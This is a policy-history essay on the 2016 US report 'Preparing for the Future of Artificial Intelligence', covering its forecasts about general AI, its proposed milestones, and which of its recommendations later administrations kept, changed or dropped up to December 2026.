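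The Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy approved of the committee's position in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (Bundy, 2017), published in *AI & Society*. He wrote that the report "wisely ignores" the Singularity, the idea that AI will exceed human intelligence and replace people as the dominant species. He called narrow systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that progress towards general AI, which he considered disappointing, would improve in the foreseeable future.

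Bundy was more critical of what the report omitted or deferred. It didn't explain how opaque systems could give doctors the explanations they need, and it didn't address the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google collect. It left the difficult questions about jobs and autonomous weapons to later documents. Bundy warned that AI might destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, and noted that some people expected professional work to be affected too. He also wanted the public to understand that excelling at Go doesn't enable a program to drive a car. The report made a similar point in a footnote.

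Bundy and the committee both assumed that general AI was far off, so their case for setting the fears aside depends on that forecast.

### "Very unlikely" by 2036

The report's text cites a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI is at least decades away. Its cover letter is more specific, saying it is "very unlikely" that machines will show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to that of humans within 20 years, or by October 2036. But a footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now, and 2030 was only 14 years away.

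The survey that the report cites doesn't support "very unlikely" either. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. A straight line between the first two dates gives, for 2036,

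10% + 40% × (2036 − 2022)/(2040 − 2022) ≈ 41%.

The line is a simplification, because the medians come from separate answers and nobody was asked about 2036. But no reasonable curve through those points would give it a very low probability.

The sample was a better reason for doubt. Only 31% of the invitations (170 of 549) led to a response. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that just 29 of the respondents were from the list of the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who go to such conferences presumably think general AI is worth pursuing. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and mostly did no technical work, although the report calls the whole group "AI researchers". The most cited authors gave later dates, 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for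 50%. The same calculation gives a lower figure for them, about 28% by 2036.

The subcommittee distrusted all such predictions, with some reason. It cited a review that found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Another review covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

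This record is a good reason to doubt confident long-range forecasts that general AI is or isn't coming, including the report's judgement that it was "very unlikely" within 20 years. The errors have also changed direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These were short-range forecasts, so they don't settle what will happen by 2036.

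### The milestones

The subcommittee's answer to bad forecasts was to keep watching. It suggested repeating expert surveys often enough to see opinions change, running prediction markets, and tracking publications and patents. It also asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. They gave three kinds of answer:

- Broader tasks: a single system handles a wider range of less structured work. The example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
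- Unified methods: one method covers applications that used to need several.
- Specific technical challenges, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

Under Recommendation 10, the subcommittee was to monitor AI, keep the list of milestones up to date, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 extended the monitoring to other countries. Recommendation 12 asked companies to tell the government about their general progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. The request had no legal force, although the subcommittee had noticed that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive. Mandatory reporting came later.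 None of the three recommendations specifies what officials should do when a milestone is reached.

AI has passed the transfer-learning milestone. Language models translate between Chinese and French and write Russian poetry without separate training for each task. AI has also largely passed the unified-methods milestone. Developers now build general-purpose models that work with text, images, audio and code, then refine them for particular uses.

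Broader tasks are the hardest to judge. In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond anything on the 2016 list. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. But mathematical problems, unlike most jobs, have precise statements and answers that a computer can often check.

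The Remote Labor Index is closer to what the researchers had in mind. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which is the best score so far but still means the model falls short on most projects. A second human professional wouldn't match the first every time either, so the score doesn't measure how close AI is to general AI. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, and nobody appears to have built the housecleaning robot yet.

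By the researchers' own signs, general AI looks much closer than it did in 2016, and "at least decades away" is no longer a safe assumption for policy. The forecast for 2036 could still come true. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that some experts think even superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. In August, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, slightly shortened their estimates of when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a narrower event than general AI.

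Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports a median date of 2050 from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The 2016 cover letter referred only to intelligence "comparable to" that of humans, so the letter could turn out to be wrong well before AI meets the panel's definition.

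## What later administrations kept, changed and dropped, 2017 to 2026

Three administrations have had the chance to act on the 2016 advice: Donald Trump's first, Joe Biden's, and Trump's second. Much of their AI policy looks like something in the 2016 documents, but a likeness can have other causes. The evidence that the documents influenced later policy comes in three grades:

- Carried over: officials reused the text or continued a programme. This is the strongest evidence.
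- Same people: someone who worked on the 2016 documents also worked on the later policy. This is weaker, because people change their minds and follow new orders.
- Resemblance: the later policy is similar, and nothing else connects the two.

### The research plan

The R&D plan has survived best of the 2016 documents. In August 2018 the Trump administration ordered an update, and nearly 50 people and organisations commented. None wanted to remove any of the plan's seven strategies, according to Michael Kratsios, the White House technology official who signed the covering letter. In June 2019 the National Science and Technology Council kept all seven, added an eighth on partnerships with companies, universities and allies, and called the 2016 work "prescient". The update left much of the 2016 text unchanged and printed new passages above it.

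The 2016 task force had also asked for a framework to coordinate agencies' AI research, since no federal working group had that job. The council created this framework, with a committee of agency heads, a subcommittee for operations and a group of research specialists, and wrote that it was implementing the 2016 recommendation. Later officials rarely credited the 2016 work so directly. The *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, documented what agencies had achieved. Those achievements are poor evidence of the plan's influence, because agencies were already funding AI research before it existed.

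Congress then made AI planning a legal requirement through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act created an AI office inside OSTP and required a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan for AI and update it at least every three years. A president who ignores an old plan still can't repeal the law without Congress.

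The Biden administration's version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (May 2023), reaffirmed the eight strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. The ninth resembles Recommendation 21 of the 2016 report, which was to build closer research ties with other countries.

The 2019 update kept the 2016 paragraph on self-improving systems and value alignment word for word, but the second update dropped it. The 2019 update also added a passage to the same chapter calling for methods to contain AI that would keep up with its growing capability, so the drafters had given the subject some thought, even if the older paragraph remained only because nobody edited it.

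The 2023 text dropped the paragraph and its four lines of research. It is blunter about the danger, listing among long-term risks an "existential risk" from general AI, whether that AI arises through self-modifying systems or in some other way. The council wrote that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but it didn't say which research. All that remains of value alignment in the chapter is a mention of the need to measure how well a system's goals match the intended ones.

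In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public how to rewrite the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes the 2023 plan to "the previous administration", but one of its sentences is almost unchanged from 2016. Both documents promise to set federal priorities "with particular attention on areas that industry is unlikely to address". The suggested topics include security, reliability and robustness, but not ethics, fairness or value alignment. The list was open-ended, though, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked that the coming research plan prioritise interpretability, robustness and control, the last of which would overlap with the dropped paragraph.

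The plan had not been published when the responses appeared in June 2025 in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), and it seems not to have been published by December 2026 either. The 2020 Act required a successor to the 2023 update by May 2026. That August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan, which may be this one.

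### The people who stayed

At least four people named in the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 R&D plan also worked on the 2023 update: Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office, Nikunj Oza of NASA, Craig Schlenoff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and David Kuehn of the Department of Transportation. D'Souza, the technical coordinator in 2016, was also the contact for the 2025 request. It was probably through staff like these that a sentence written under Obama got into a notice issued under Trump nine years later.

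The two leaders of the 2016 task force later moved into more senior posts. Lynne Parker joined OSTP in 2018, under Trump, and became deputy US chief technology officer. In 2021 she became the first director of the AI office created by the 2020 Act, and in January 2025 she returned as OSTP's principal deputy director. Jason Matheny worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House from 2021, then left in 2022 to run RAND. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND played a key part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI.

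Most of the people who wrote the report moved to other organisations. Ed Felten joined the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews government counterterrorism programmes, and Terah Lyons became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies.

None of this shows that the people involved held on to the 2016 conclusions. Biden's order required companies to report on their most powerful models, whereas the 2016 report had only asked for updates. If Politico was right about RAND's role, an organisation run by one of the leaders of the 2016 effort helped replace part of the report's advice.

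### Did Obama and Trump share a light touch?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the Obama and first Trump administrations both took a light-touch approach to AI, relying on existing agencies and voluntary standards, and that the Biden administration departed from it. He traces the approach to the Clinton administration's 1997 policy on internet commerce.

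His best evidence is memorandum M-21-06, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent to agencies in November 2020. OMB told them to consider whether a new rule was necessary, weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and avoid needlessly hampering innovation. The 2016 subcommittee's method for regulators covered much the same points.

The first evidence that the Trump administration broke with Obama's approach is its view of jobs. In December 2016 Obama's economists proposed wage insurance, longer unemployment benefits and far more money for training. In March 2017 Trump's treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI wasn't even on the administration's radar screen and was 50 to 100 years away.

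Guidance to regulators also changed. The subcommittee had asked them to check whether existing rules were good enough. The 2020 memorandum warned them against holding AI to an impossibly high standard, which puts more of the burden on anyone who wants a rule. Only the research plan got an update, and the National Science and Technology Council stated in 2019 that this plan recommended no policy or regulation, so the report on policy had no direct successor.

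Thierer is largely right about regulation, but his argument doesn't apply to the economics report. Even on regulation, OMB's 2020 advice only resembles the 2016 report. Both administrations worked under Executive Order 12866, a 1993 order that requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits and consider alternatives before they regulate, so OMB would probably have given similar advice even if nobody there had read the 2016 report.

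### From compulsory reports to early access

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required much more of companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their measures to protect the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests.

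The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 is about 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, at about a fifth of the threshold.

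This computing-power threshold was easier to apply than the 2016 milestones because a company can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and as methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but hadn't finalized it. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the goal and called for an action plan.

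The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. In the plan, the administration told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and told NIST to take references to misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its guidance on AI risk. It kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, but had already renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan gave the center the job of testing leading models for national security risks.

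On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days with their most powerful models before release. Cameron (2026) treated this as a reversal in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the framework is voluntary, and the order also covers AI in cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime.

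Within ten days it was unclear how voluntary the arrangement would be. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. An official said the administration had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that officials would not disclose details, which makes the framework hard to judge.

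Under either description, the June order differs greatly from the 2016 approach, which relied on the agency already in charge of each product. General-purpose models have no such agency, and the order provides for the government to examine the model itself before release.

The order's cybersecurity provisions are about how people might use the models, so they don't show that fears of superintelligence now drive federal policy. The language of a second order, on 29 September, doesn't show this either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that it would replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the new term presumably also covers ordinary AI such as spam filters. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead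 of regulating them.

### The fate of eight recommendations

The table shows the status of eight of the report's 23 recommendations in December 2026 and the strongest evidence linking each outcome to the 2016 text.

| Number | Subject | Outcome | Link to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open government data for AI | Partly done | Resemblance |
| 7 | Sharing safety data on vehicles | Partly done | Resemblance |
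| 9 | Evolving rules for self-driving vehicles and drones | Partly done | Programme carried over |
| 10 | Monitoring AI, especially milestones | Partly done | Text carried over |
| 11 | Watching AI in other countries | Done | Resemblance |
| 12 | Updates from industry | Reversed in 2025, partly done since | Resemblance |
| 16 | Effective and fair federal systems | Partly done, with some fairness rules reversed | Resemblance |
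| 23 | A single policy on autonomous weapons | Dropped | None |

**Open data.** Recommendation 2 was for agencies to prioritise open training data, possibly through an "Open Data for AI" initiative that would release a large number of government datasets. The OPEN Government Data Act, signed in January 2019, made openness the default for federal data. A month later, in Executive Order 13859, Trump told agencies to look for ways to give AI researchers more access to federal data and models. The act did not originate with the report, because members of Congress had introduced the bill in April 2016, six months before the report came out.

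Progress was also slow. In 2023 the National Science and Technology Council conceded that some government datasets were obscure, hard to find or hard to use. OMB didn't issue its main guidance on open data under the act until January 2025. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses a secure Energy Department platform to train AI on federal scientific data. That could help science without making the data open.

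**Monitoring and industry updates.** The subcommittee that wrote the report kept its duty to watch for milestones, and the 2023 description of its work repeats the 2016 wording almost exactly. But it doesn't seem to have published a new list of milestones, so Recommendation 10 is only partly done. There is clearer evidence of action on Recommendation 11. In autumn 2025, for example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Policy on Recommendation 12 has changed most often. Companies promised to share information on risks in July 2023, Biden made some reporting compulsory that October, Trump ended that requirement, and the June 2026 order brought back a voluntary form of reporting.

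**Fairness in federal systems.** The most detailed version of Recommendation 16 was OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. Agencies had to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its likely effects and monitor it in use. If the AI affected rights, they also had to look for unfair differences between groups, reduce them, and give people a way to appeal. An agency that couldn't comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or a waiver.

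Trump's OMB replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept the testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" AI but gave agencies another year to comply. It dropped the specific duty to find and reduce disparities between groups. In December 2025, OMB told agencies in M-26-04 to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. Recommendation 16 never defined fairness, so each administration could use its own definition. The testing has probably lasted because Congress, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI.

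The subcommittee had wanted the Department of Transportation to work with industry on sharing data. In June 2021 the department's road safety agency went further and ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. It relaxed the order in June 2025, extending the deadlines for some reports and requiring companies to report fewer minor crashes. The published reports don't include total miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

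The rules for automated vehicles kept evolving, in line with Recommendation 9. The first Trump administration revised Obama's vehicle policy in September 2017 and cut the 15-point safety assessment to 12 voluntary points. In 2022 regulators adapted crash-protection standards to vehicles without a steering wheel, and in 2025 they made exemptions easier to get. The report deserves little credit for these changes, because they continued a programme the Department of Transportation had started before it came out. There is still no federal standard for how well the software must drive. Since 2021, drone operators have been able to fly at night and over people under certain conditions, and in August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight.

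**Autonomous weapons.** In Recommendation 23, the National Science and Technology Council called for finishing a government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, consistent with the laws of war. Officials from several agencies were already discussing the policy. The Defense Department also had a 2012 directive that required senior officials to approve a weapon that could select and attack targets with lethal force on its own, both before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive neither banned nor encouraged autonomous weapons.

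The Defense Department revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. It kept the two rounds of approval, added the department's ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to support the reviews. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security also covered the intelligence agencies, but it dealt with AI in general and didn't set a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. No administration has published one. The 2023 directive binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has carried out its own drone strikes.
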